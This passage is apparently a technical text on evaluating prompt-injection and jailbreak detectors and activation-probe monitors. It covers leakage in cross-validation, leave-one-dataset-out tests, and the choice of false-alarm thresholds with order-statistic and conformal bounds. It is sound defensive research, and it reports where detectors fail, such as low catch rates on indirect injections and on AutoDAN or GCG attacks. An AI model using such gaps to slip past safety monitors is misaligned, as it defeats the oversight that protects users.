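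Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, measure leakage by comparing random and grouped splits. They evaluate a vendor's own injection detector on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. They run five-fold cross-validation once with rows assigned to folds at random and once with rows assigned by group, keeping everything else the same. Two rows belong to the same group if they are chunks of one prompt or if MinHash estimates their similarity at about 0.8 or more. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one fold. The drop in F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) from random to grouped folds estimates how much leakage inflates the random-split score. An earlier version grouped the rows without stratifying, which mixed the effect of leakage with that of differences in the share of attacks between folds.

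The comparison is a good idea, but Goehausen and Sousa don't give the size of the drop, and they take their headline figures, 95.4% recall at a 1.0% false-positive rate, from the random folds. None of the prompts was long enough to be split into chunks, so the groups were based only on near-duplicates. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that MinHash misses heavy paraphrases and translations.

Another of their checks can't detect leakage. They shuffle the labels and confirm that the detector's existing predictions match the shuffled labels only as often as expected by chance. A detector that had memorised every test prompt would also pass, because shuffled labels are unrelated to any detector's predictions.

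### Shared source datasets

Two prompts with no text in common can still share the formatting, length and tone of the dataset they came from. Fomin measured how much this helps detectors, using linear probes on a language model's activations and 18 datasets. The datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and cover plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and ordinary text. Fomin evaluated the probes with five-fold cross-validation on random rows and then with leave-one-dataset-out (LODO), which trains on all source datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats for each. Two password datasets with the same system prompt counted as one, which left 17.

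With Llama-3.1-8B as the model, the AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO, which means that the share of attack and benign pairs the detector ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUROC was 0.997 on the official test sets of six of the datasets, so holding out data from the same sources didn't reveal the problem either. Three other models did almost equally well in cross-validation, but under LODO the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 with Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 with Qwen-3.5-4B and from 0.998 to 0.829 with Qwen-3.5-2B.

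The table shows accuracy on the six datasets with official test sets, for Llama-3.1-8B at a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks, hijacking) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire (jailbreaks, role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
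| enron (ordinary emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard (context manipulation) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset (instruction overrides) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, and the deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so the small gaps between the columns mean little. The Enron row shows that leakage can hide false alarms as well as misses. The detector flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, but 17.4% when it didn't. Results under LODO also varied between models in ways that cross-validation did not reveal. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

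Fomin also trained a classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the attack detector, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into parts meant to be easier to interpret. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time.

Eleven of the 17 datasets have a single class: six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A classifier can therefore label prompts from these datasets correctly just by recognising their source. Across the whole pool, a classifier that recognised only the source and always gave that source's more common label would be right about 90% of the time.

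Single-class datasets can't explain the whole gap between cross-validation and LODO, which still averaged 12.5 points across five datasets with reasonable numbers of both classes. Fomin also identified 14 features that looked like shortcuts, because their weight in the detector depended on one particular dataset being in the training data. Removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their data sources didn't close the gap either. They changed LODO accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

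### Leakage or distribution shift

LODO removes more than leakage. Leaving mosscap out of the training data removes its formatting and near-duplicates, but also almost all the examples of password extraction. The 20-point drop on mosscap could therefore come partly from losing shortcuts and partly from the difficulty of detecting a kind of attack with few training examples.

The objection is right about what the gap means, and Fomin more or less concedes this by using the phrase "true distribution shift" in the title. The amount of training data doesn't explain the gap, since each LODO detector was trained on at least 90,000 prompts and each cross-validation detector on about 84,000. Part of the gap may come from the way Fomin calculated AUROC. A dataset with one class has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores of 17 detectors, each trained on different data. If one detector gives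 higher scores to all inputs, pooling lowers the AUROC even if every detector ranks its own inputs well. Accuracy also falls, though it doesn't have this particular problem.

Fomin also tested the detectors after leaving out a whole category of datasets from training, instead of just one dataset. Accuracy on indirect injections was 62.3% when the training data still included other datasets of indirect injections, and 61.6% when it didn't. For jailbreaks the figures were 70.8% and 69.8%. Examples of the same kind of attack from other sources had hardly helped, which suggests that much of what the detectors learn about an attack is particular to the dataset. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell much more, from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two datasets in that category, AdvBench and HarmBench, are very similar, so leaving out only one of them was a weak test.

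Which split to use depends on the claim. A company that expects attacks from the same sources as its training data can use a grouped split. If it expects attacks from new sources, LODO fits better, although the result still depends on whether the public datasets resemble its traffic. Running random, grouped and LODO splits on the same test prompts would show how much of the drop comes from near-duplicates and templates and how much from the change of source.

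When a source contains only attacks or only harmless prompts, leaving it out alone tests the detector on just one class of unfamiliar data. If the attacks are unfamiliar but all the harmless prompts come from known sources, a detector can do well by flagging whatever looks unfamiliar. Narendra therefore leaves out one attack source and one harmless source together, and repeats this for every pair, which takes 24 rounds for six sources of direct attacks and four harmless sources. The average of recall on attacks and accuracy on harmless prompts was 77% to 84% for direct attacks, depending on the model, and 91% to 92% for indirect ones.

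### Splits by date, and pretraining

Splitting the data by date means training on attacks from before a certain day and testing on later ones, which matches the order in which attacks reach a deployed detector. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

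Splitting by date alone can leave the same template in both the training and test data. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks use only 76 templates, which come from a website where users voted on them. Piet and colleagues simulated daily use by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day, favouring templates that were popular or rising, so a template from the training month can turn up again in the autumn. They gave each jailbreak a different harmful request so that a detector couldn't memorise the requests. But the 5.5% miss rate averages over old and new templates, and the rate on new ones was probably higher.

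Retraining the detector every week on its own predictions raised recall over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%, at a 0.1% false-positive rate. But the retrained detector caught only 9% of the prompts made with AutoDAN and 12% of those made with GCG, two automated attack methods absent from the data. The high recall may also be partly due to the source shortcut, since the harmless prompts come from WildChat and nearly all the jailbreaks come from elsewhere. Piet and colleagues calculated a margin of 0.06 points for the 99.7% from ten training runs. This margin covers the randomness of training but not the choice of templates, which is likely to matter far more because most of the attacks were built from just 76 templates.

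A date split also applies only to the data the developers used, not to the base model's pretraining data. Piet and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, so its pretraining data could have included any of these jailbreaks. Goehausen and Sousa think the best-known public injection datasets are almost certainly in the pretraining data of modern models. It is unclear how much this helps a detector, because pretraining on a prompt is different from training on its label. Developers can rarely search a base model's pretraining data, so the practical remedy is to test on attacks written after its training cutoff, or on private ones that have never been online.

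### A fall from 1.000 to 0.000

When a detector does much worse on a new test set, one possible explanation is that the old one was contaminated. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) tested ProtectAI-v2, one of the injection detectors in Biswas's study. Its F1 was 1.000 on 50 prompts they had a language model write, and 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench. They concluded that the detector had memorised public attacks like those among the 50 prompts and failed on attacks published after its release.

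A mismatch between the detector and the benchmark explains the F1 of zero better. The harmful half of JailbreakBench consists of plain requests, like the one about the fake charity, with no injected instruction or jailbreak technique. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes the model as a detector of prompt injections and warns that it does not detect jailbreaks. In Fomin's tests, the same detector caught 100% of password extraction attempts, 73.6% of jailbreaks, 8% of indirect injections and 0% of plain harmful requests. Since it caught no plain harmful requests, one would expect an F1 of zero on JailbreakBench whether or not it had memorised anything.

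The harmful requests weren't all new either, since 18% come from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. The zero is also odd. Neves and colleagues say they ranked the detectors by their best F1 over a range of thresholds, but a threshold low enough to flag everything gives an F1 of 0.67 on a set that is half attacks. The range they tried must not have included a threshold that low.

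None of this rules out contamination. A perfect score on 50 prompts could mean that the detector had memorised similar ones, or that they were easy. To find out, one would have to compare its recall on injections of the same kind from before and after its release. Protect AI's own evaluation is closer to a relevant test. On its evaluation data, recall was 99.94% and precision 99.92%. On 20,000 prompts from datasets the detector hadn't trained on, recall was 99.74% and precision 91.59%. Recall barely changed, but the second set of results, which includes a reported accuracy of 95.25%, implies a false-positive rate of about 9%.

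### Repeated looks at the test set

A team can leak test data without training on it, by using the test set to choose between versions of its detector. Suppose it tries 20 versions on the same 200 attacks, and each has a true recall of 90%. If the versions miss different attacks, the best one will score about 94% on average, but it would score about 90% on fresh attacks.

Neves and colleagues scored at least eight versions of their detector, GuardNet, on the 50 prompts, each at its best threshold. The final version reached an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.77 at the default threshold of 0.5. On JailbreakBench its best F1 was 0.71, only slightly above the 0.67 for flagging everything. Some of the drop must come from the change of task, since the JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests. Neves and colleagues themselves warn that choosing a threshold on the final test data gives optimistic results.

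Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why this is hard to correct afterwards. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons would have worked if the team had fixed its 20 versions in advance. But teams usually look at one result before deciding what to try next, so the later versions depend on the test data in ways nobody has written down.

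One of their results suggests that whoever holds the test set should tell the developers only whether a version passed. If an analysis on fresh data would mislead with probability β, then after the team has learned k bits of information from the same data, the probability is at most 2^k × β. If β is one in a million, this limit is about one in a thousand after ten yes-or-no answers, such as "recall is at least 85%". A count of catches out of 200 can reveal more than seven bits, so after ten such counts the limit can exceed 1 and guarantee nothing.

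Dwork and colleagues also describe Thresholdout, an algorithm through which a team can query the held-out data without seeing it directly. If a result on the training data agrees with the held-out data, the algorithm only confirms that they agree. Otherwise, it returns a figure with random noise added. This allows a very large number of queries as long as few of them reveal overfitting. The guarantees require independent samples, but attacks from a few families aren't independent. With 200 attacks, using the test set once is simpler.

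### Choosing a threshold inside cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every prompt as test data at some point, so no prompts are obviously available for choosing the threshold. If the team pools the scores from all the folds and picks the threshold that gives the best result on them, it is choosing the threshold on the test data.

Nested cross-validation avoids this with a second split inside each round. The team sets one outer fold aside and divides the rest into an inner training part and an inner validation part. It trains on the training part, chooses the settings and the threshold on the validation part, and then scores the outer fold at that threshold. It repeats this procedure for each outer fold. The inner split has to keep the same groups together as the outer one, or the team will choose the threshold using attacks that look easier to detect than new ones would.

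Goehausen and Sousa follow this procedure in part. In each of five rounds they keep 15% of the training data for choosing the threshold, and the chosen thresholds were 0.65, 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.55. They call this tight clustering, which overstates the agreement, though F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7% in all five rounds. For the headline result they apply one threshold to all 16 benchmarks, which is better than adjusting it for each. But they say they chose it on the scores from the outer folds, taking the threshold with the highest F1 among those with at most 1% false positives. Elsewhere they say it came from the inner data. If the first description is right, the 1.0% false-positive rate is a condition they set, like the company's 5 in 500.

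Narendra's choice of which layer to read shows how outer data can influence a choice that should be made without it. For each pair of left-out datasets, Narendra compared the layers using only the remaining datasets. A real system needs a single layer, so Narendra averaged these comparisons over all pairs and used the best layer in every test. A dataset left out in one round is part of the inner data in others, so every test dataset had some influence on the choice. The effect is probably small, because accuracy was similar across a wide band of layers.

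### Why the spread across folds is not a confidence interval

Suppose the company runs five-fold cross-validation on its 200 attacks and gets recalls of 85%, 87.5%, 90%, 92.5% and 95%. Many papers would report this as 90% ± 4%, where 4 is the standard deviation of the five results. That standard deviation describes how much recall varies between tests of 40 attacks, while the average is computed from all 200. Dividing it by √5 gives 1.8 points, which is a valid standard error only if the five results are independent. They aren't, because any two of the five detectors share three quarters of their training data, and each attack is used in both training and testing. If the 200 attacks happen to be unusually easy, all five results will be too high, and their spread won't show it.

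Bengio and Grandvalet (2003), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of a k-fold cross-validation result is unbiased for every kind of data, and showed that simple estimates can be far too low. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, give an example with 90 observations and 1,000 features, where intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%.

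Bates and colleagues propose a remedy that they also call nested cross-validation, but with a different purpose. They use the inner rounds to estimate how far the cross-validation result tends to be from the true error, and widen the interval to match. In many of their examples, this brought the coverage close to the intended level. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) reports the same for a model of survival times, if the procedure is repeated often enough. Both methods rely on independent observations, so neither would account for attack families without changes.

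The spread in recall across folds can be misleadingly small or large, depending on how families are divided among the folds. Suppose the detectors catch every prompt from nine families and none from the tenth. If each of five folds contains four prompts from every family, recall is 90% in every fold and the spread is zero. If each fold instead contains two whole families, the same catches give a recall of 100% in four folds and 50% in the fifth, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

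Cross-validation also leaves the final detector untested, because the company would normally train it on all the data after the five rounds. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other samples of the same kind, and gives little information about how a particular model's error differs from that average. The thresholds of the five earlier detectors ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, which suggests that the final detector's scores may also be on a different scale, so it needs its own threshold.

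## Choose and lock the threshold

The company set its threshold so that at most 5 of its 500 calibration prompts scored above it. That matches its 1% false-alarm budget on the calibration set, but a threshold set this way has about a 62% chance of flagging more than 1% of harmless prompts in use. The same short calculation can find a stricter threshold that is far more likely to stay within the budget. A false-alarm budget is only one of several rules for setting thresholds, and the same detector can behave very differently depending on the rule.

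### What each rule does to the same detector

Suppose a detector's raw scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless prompts and on 3 for attacks. The detector converts each raw score into a probability of attack on the assumption that half of all prompts are attacks, so a raw score of 1.5 becomes 0.5. The table shows the threshold each rule would give with unlimited data.

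| Rule | Raw threshold | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% |
| Maximum F1, 1 test input in 2 is an attack | 1.46 | 94% | 7.3% |
| Maximum F1, 1 in 6 is an attack | 1.94 | 85% | 2.6% |
| Maximum F1, 1 in 100 is an attack | 2.77 | 59% | 0.3% |
| Weighted cost, FPR counts 5 times as much as the miss rate | 2.04 | 83% | 2.1% |
| False-alarm budget of 1% | 2.33 | 75% | 1.0% |

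Using a vendor's default threshold requires no data from the user. But 0.5 is a sensible threshold only if the score is an accurate probability for the user's own traffic and a false alarm is as harmful as a missed attack. If 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, a prompt that this detector scores at 0.5 has about a 0.1% chance of being an attack.

A threshold of 0.5 is too high for other detectors. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, describes 0.5 as common practice. It finds that two fine-tuned safety classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, reach their highest F1 at a threshold of around 0.1. That peak comes from the benchmark's own results, so it may differ on other data. Biswas needed a threshold of 0.004 to hold the larger Prompt Guard's false-alarm rate to 1%.

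Maximising F1 makes the threshold depend on the share of attacks in the test set. In the table, the same rule gives a false-positive rate of 7.3% or 0.3%, depending only on how many harmless prompts the team collected. A team that maximises F1 on a balanced benchmark has in effect tuned its detector for traffic in which half the inputs are attacks.

A weighted-cost rule minimises w₁F + w₂(1 − R), where F is the false-positive rate, R is recall and the weights are the team's choice. Because the weights apply to rates, they combine how bad each mistake is with how common each kind of input is. If a false alarm costs c₁, a miss costs c₂ and a share π of inputs are attacks, the average cost per input is

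(1 − π)F × c₁ + π(1 − R) × c₂

The 5-to-1 weighting in the table therefore implies that one miss is about 200 times as bad as one false alarm if 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, and about 20 times as bad if 1 in 100 is. Teams that choose weights by intuition may not realise which ratio they have assumed.

Some teams choose a threshold without an explicit rule. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a filter for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when its estimated probability of being unsafe reaches 0.43. The developers chose 0.43 on 348 development prompts "to balance" recall against false alarms, and keep a second setting of 0.35 for users who want higher recall. Without a formula for the balance, nobody else could derive 0.43 from the same data or know how to reset the threshold when the data change.

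With a false-alarm budget, the chosen threshold is the one that gives the highest recall without exceeding a fixed false-positive rate (FPR). *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) applies this rule to training data, and its threshold flags either all or none of the harmless inputs that share a score. Its results also show why recall at a budget should be reported with the realized FPR. With thresholds set for 10% false alarms, averaging a model's scores over 15 prompts gave 0.09 points more recall than the best single prompt for that budget, but the realized FPR was 0.86 points higher, so the two methods weren't compared at the same operating point.

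### Choosing the threshold on the test set

The company might sort its test scores and find three attacks just below the threshold, with no harmless prompts among them. Lowering the threshold slightly would then raise recall from 90% to 91.5% without adding any false alarms. In a fresh sample, the attacks would score a little differently, and some harmless prompts would probably fall between the old and new thresholds. Any rule that picks the best threshold on the test data exploits chance patterns like this one.

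Studies of medical screening tests often choose a cut-off and report its accuracy on the same patients, and researchers have measured the resulting bias. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, studied a nine-question test for depression. They pooled 44,503 people from 100 studies, 4,541 of them with major depression, and treated this pool as the whole population. They then drew 1,000 random samples from it at each of four sizes. In each sample, they picked the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and specificity (the share of people without depression who test negative).

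Samples of 100 people overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on average, and samples of 1,000 by 1.8 points. The bias did not appear when Levis and colleagues fixed the cut-off in advance. Specificity stayed within a point of its true value at every sample size, probably because only one person in ten had depression, which made sensitivity the noisier figure and let the search for a cut-off inflate it more by chance. Attacks are usually the scarcer class in a detector test too, so one would expect recall to be overstated in the same way.

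The chosen cut-off also varies widely between samples. Levis and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same design, in which the "best" cut-off on a postnatal depression questionnaire ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100 people and from 8 to 13 in samples of 1,000. Some methods are less prone to the bias, but *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values* (2008) found that they did worse when their assumptions failed, and that reliable estimates still needed large samples.

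A sample of 1,000 in the depression study contained about 100 cases. The company has 200 attacks, so if they were independent, tuning a single threshold on them might inflate recall by only one or two percentage points. But attacks from the same family carry less information than independent ones, and teams often tune several settings at once, so the bias could be much larger.

Applying the budget rule to the test set causes a different problem. Many papers report "recall at 1% FPR", with the threshold taken from the harmless half of the test data. The attacks play no part in that choice, so the recall isn't inflated in the way the depression figures were. But the team chose the threshold to produce the 1%, so it isn't a measurement of the detector's false-positive rate. With 1,000 harmless test prompts and a threshold that flags 10 of them, the true rate exceeds 1% about 58% of the time.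 The recall figure is useful for comparing detectors, but no operator could have set that threshold before the test.

### A threshold that keeps to its budget

Let m be the number of harmless calibration prompts and a the budget. The team sets the threshold at the r-th highest of the m scores and flags only inputs that score strictly above it. If no scores are tied, this produces r − 1 alarms on the calibration set. The company's rule produces 5 alarms, so r = 6.

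Somewhere on the scale is a score c that exactly a share a of all harmless traffic exceeds. The team doesn't know c, but its threshold is over budget exactly when it lies below c. The r-th largest calibration score lies below c only if fewer than r calibration scores lie above c. Each calibration prompt independently has probability a of scoring above c, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. Therefore

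P(true FPR > a) = P(Binomial(m, a) ≤ r − 1)

The formula is exact when scores are continuous. It does not depend on the detector's quality or the distribution of its scores. For the company, m is 500 and a is 1%.

| Threshold | Calibration alarms | Average true FPR | Chance that true FPR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest score | 0 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 2nd largest | 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 3rd largest | 2 | 0.6% | 12% |
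| 4th largest | 3 | 0.8% | 26% |
| 5th largest | 4 | 1.0% | 44% |
| 6th largest | 5 | 1.2% | 62% |

The averages come from ranking the scores. A new harmless prompt's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 501 places among the calibration scores, so it has an r in 501 chance of exceeding the r-th largest.

If the company wants 95% confidence that its true rate is within budget, it has to set the threshold at the second-largest score, which allows one calibration alarm instead of five. The higher threshold lowers recall. If 12 of the 180 attacks caught at the old threshold had scored below the new one, recall would drop from 90% to 84%.

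The fresh test data reduce but don't remove the company's doubt about its existing threshold. With 5 alarms in 500 calibration prompts and 8 in 1,000 test prompts, the probability that the true alarm rate exceeds 1% is P(Binomial(1,500, 1%) ≤ 13), or about 36%.

More calibration data let the team set a threshold closer to the budget with the same confidence.

| Harmless calibration prompts | Alarms allowed at 95% confidence | As a share of the prompts |
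|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 38 | 0.8% |

If the threshold is set at the largest score among m harmless calibration prompts, the chance that the false-positive rate exceeds a budget of a is (1 − a)^m. Keeping that chance to 5% or less takes at least 59 prompts for a 5% budget, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, the refusal rate Cunningham and colleagues set for their research classifiers. At the minimum, the highest-scoring prompt alone determines the threshold, so one odd harmless prompt can make recall very poor.

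### Neyman-Pearson classification

Statisticians call the general approach Neyman-Pearson classification, which means capping the more important error rate and then minimizing the other. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned the formula above into an "umbrella algorithm" that works with any classifier that outputs a score. Applied to a detector, the algorithm would train it on all the attacks and half of the harmless examples, then set the threshold from the detector's scores on the other half.

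They also tested the usual rule on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 examples each, with about half the examples from the class to protect. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of that class in the dataset crossed it. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate below 5%. Averaging the error rate over five folds gave the same result. With the umbrella algorithm, at least 95% of the thresholds had a true error rate within the 5% limit.

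Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, prefer a cap on one error rate to weighting the errors when people can't agree on the weights. They also offer a method for samples too small for the umbrella algorithm, such as a lung cancer dataset with 31 patients in the more important class, where the algorithm needs 59. The method assumes that the data follow bell curves and calculates the threshold from the fitted curves. This is risky for a detector with a low cap, since the threshold then depends on the extreme tail, where the team has almost no scores to check the assumption against.

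Gao applied the order-statistic rule to monitors that read a model's activations, with 95% confidence and false-positive budgets of 5% and 10%. For the 5% budget, the rule allowed the 12th-largest score as the threshold with 372 independent harmless requests, but only the largest score with 69 inputs. One setting had 23 independent cases, too few for either budget, so the monitor had no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao records this as an abstention because listing a false-positive rate of 0% would suggest that the monitor had a perfect threshold.

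Gao also counts false alarms per task. In one benchmark each case had ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted against the budget. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of cases with ten safe attempts will have at least one. The remedy is to use the highest score among each case's safe attempts as its calibration score. The sample size m is then the number of cases, which is much smaller than the number of attempts.

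### What the calibration data have to be like

The guarantee holds only if the calibration prompts are drawn independently from the same population as the harmless traffic the detector will face. If the traffic changes, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, one of Gao's thresholds was certified for a 10% false-alarm rate but gave 18.7% on the test set.

Calibration prompts taken from a company's logged traffic may include a few unnoticed attacks labelled as harmless. These attacks score high and push the threshold up, so the detector misses more attacks. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) shows that the umbrella algorithm still keeps the capped error rate below its limit under this kind of mislabelling, but makes far more errors of the other kind.

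In one of their examples, scores follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, and 15% of the examples labelled as the protected class belong to the other one. For a 5% cap, these wrong labels move the threshold from 1.64 to 2.52. For a detector, this means the true false-positive rate drops to 0.6% and recall falls from 64% to 30%. At smaller false-positive budgets, a few wrong labels are enough to distort the threshold. The company's 95% threshold is its second-largest calibration score, so two unnoticed attacks among the 500 prompts could determine it. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring calibration prompts before the threshold is locked, and judge each one by the definition of an attack that the team wrote down earlier. Removing prompts just because they score high could make the threshold too low to keep false positives within the budget.

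### Conformal p-values and a guarantee on average

Conformal prediction offers a weaker guarantee from the same ranking. For a new input x, the conformal p-value is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as x's) / (m + 1)

and the detector flags x if p(x) is at most the budget. With 500 calibration prompts and a 1% budget, it flags x only if at most 4 calibration scores are as high as x's, which means that x has to score above the fifth-largest. The p-value describes how unusual x would be among harmless inputs. It is not the probability that x is harmless.

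The conformal guarantee is that a new harmless input has at most a 1% chance of being flagged, averaged over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. The threshold the team actually chose can still have a false positive rate above 1%. If 100 teams each drew 500 harmless prompts and used the fifth-largest score as the threshold, their true false positive rates would average just under 1%, but about 44 of the teams would be above 1%. With the second-largest score, about 4 would be. A team that recalibrates every week might be satisfied with a guarantee on the average, but one that will run the same threshold for a year has more reason to want a guarantee that its own threshold is very likely to stay within 1%.

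The conformal average requires only exchangeability, meaning that the calibration inputs and the new input would be equally likely in any order, but the high-probability bound requires independence, as Gao points out. Suppose all 500 calibration prompts and the next prompt come from the same customer, chosen at random. The prompts are exchangeable, so the conformal average holds. But the threshold is fitted to that one customer, and its false-positive rate across all customers could be far over budget.

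Bista and colleagues give a limit on how much a change in traffic can weaken the conformal guarantee. If the distributions of harmless inputs in calibration and in use differ by a total variation distance of ε (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), the chance of a false alarm is at most the budget plus ε. With a 1% budget and a distance of 3 percentage points, the limit is 4%, four times the budget.

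Their system, ConformalGuard, also uses p-values to decide how to handle each email. Emails with a p-value above 0.10 pass, those between 0.01 and 0.10 go to an analyst, and those between 0.005 and 0.01 go to a specialist. The system blocks emails at or below 0.005, and staff can undo the block. On average, at most 0.5% of legitimate emails should be blocked, and at most 10% should be reviewed or blocked.

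### Scores with too few distinct values

Bista and colleagues compared conformal thresholds with thresholds tuned on validation data, for three classifiers and a 1% budget. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on emails, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing. Most of the unwanted emails were ordinary spam, so recall here covers both spam and phishing.

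| Classifier | Distinct scores | Tuned threshold: recall, FPR | Conformal threshold: recall, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 99.6%, 0.8% | 99.5%, 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 93.8%, 4.0% | 87.5%, 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 88.7%, 1.5% | 56.4%, 0.1% |

Claude gave only 11 distinct scores, such as 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, so there were equally few thresholds to choose from. Moving the threshold by one score raised its false-positive rate from 0.8% to 4.0%. The same step raised GPT-4o's rate from 0.1% to 1.5%, so keeping it within 1% meant operating at 0.1% and losing 32 points of recall. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o for this use.

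Recalibrating the scores doesn't help. Temperature scaling (which stretches or compresses all the probabilities by one formula) and isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function to them) both give equal outputs for equal inputs, so 150 legitimate emails that share a score of 0.7 will still share a score afterwards. For Claude and GPT-4o, both methods gave exactly the same results as the tuned threshold.

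The lack of a finite-sample guarantee, which Bista and colleagues blame for the overshoot of the tuned thresholds, can't fully explain Claude's overshoot. They tuned on 1,705 legitimate emails, and a threshold with a true false-positive rate near 4% would almost never flag 1% or fewer of them. For both models, the tuned threshold was the first available point past the budget. This would happen if the procedure found the 99th-percentile score and flagged every email at or above it, including ties. If so, a simple rule that counted ties correctly would have avoided most of Claude's overshoot without conformal theory.

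The order-statistic bound allows flagging only scores above the threshold, but Gao's original code also flagged scores equal to it. Correcting this changed no decisions because no test score equaled a threshold. It would have changed many if there had been only 11 distinct scores.

Getting a finer score from the same model works better. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o at a nonzero temperature, so that its answers varied, and averaged three answers per email. Compared with using one such answer, averaging three raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and recall under the conformal threshold from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false-positive rate stayed at 0.5%. This method requires three model calls per email.

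Breaking ties at random raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0% at a false-positive rate of 1.1%. But 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw, and two runs disagreed on 7.0% of emails. An analyst would have trouble explaining why the system blocked one email and passed an identical one.

Detectors that reason before they answer can have an even coarser score. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a safety classifier for images and text that writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. When the score was the probability of the verdict token, 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1. With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, the classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall. If more than 1% of harmless inputs score 1, the threshold has to be so high that almost no input can cross it, even if many attacks also score 1.

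Averaging several runs would probably help this classifier less than it helped GPT-4o. When Na had the classifier reason again about the same inputs, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, so most averages would still be 0 or 1. Na recommends a classifier that gives its score in one pass, without reasoning, and built one whose scores are spread out enough to make the threshold adjustable.

Some detectors output only a label, without a score to threshold. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a model designed to answer "safe" or "unsafe" in its first token, so that the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. The paper argues that Qwen3Guard can't be given a threshold because its answer begins with a fixed heading. An operator who runs Qwen3Guard locally could still read the probabilities at the position where the label appears. Someone who receives only the finished text can't, and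 has to accept the vendor's built-in operating point.

### Gemini's probes and a threshold based on costs

Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds for their cyberattack probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates on the validation data. They gave a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the miss rate on each set of attacks, and 2 to the false-positive rate on "hard negatives". These are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as one about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. They weighted ordinary traffic so heavily because they wanted to flag almost none of it, but they accepted an occasional false alarm on a security question.

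Only three of the nine datasets had a validation portion: ordinary short prompts, short attacks, and attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The hard negatives had none, so their weight of 2 affected the final test error but not the threshold. In the validation data used to set the threshold, one point of false positives on ordinary prompts counted as much as ten points of misses on one attack set, or five points on each.

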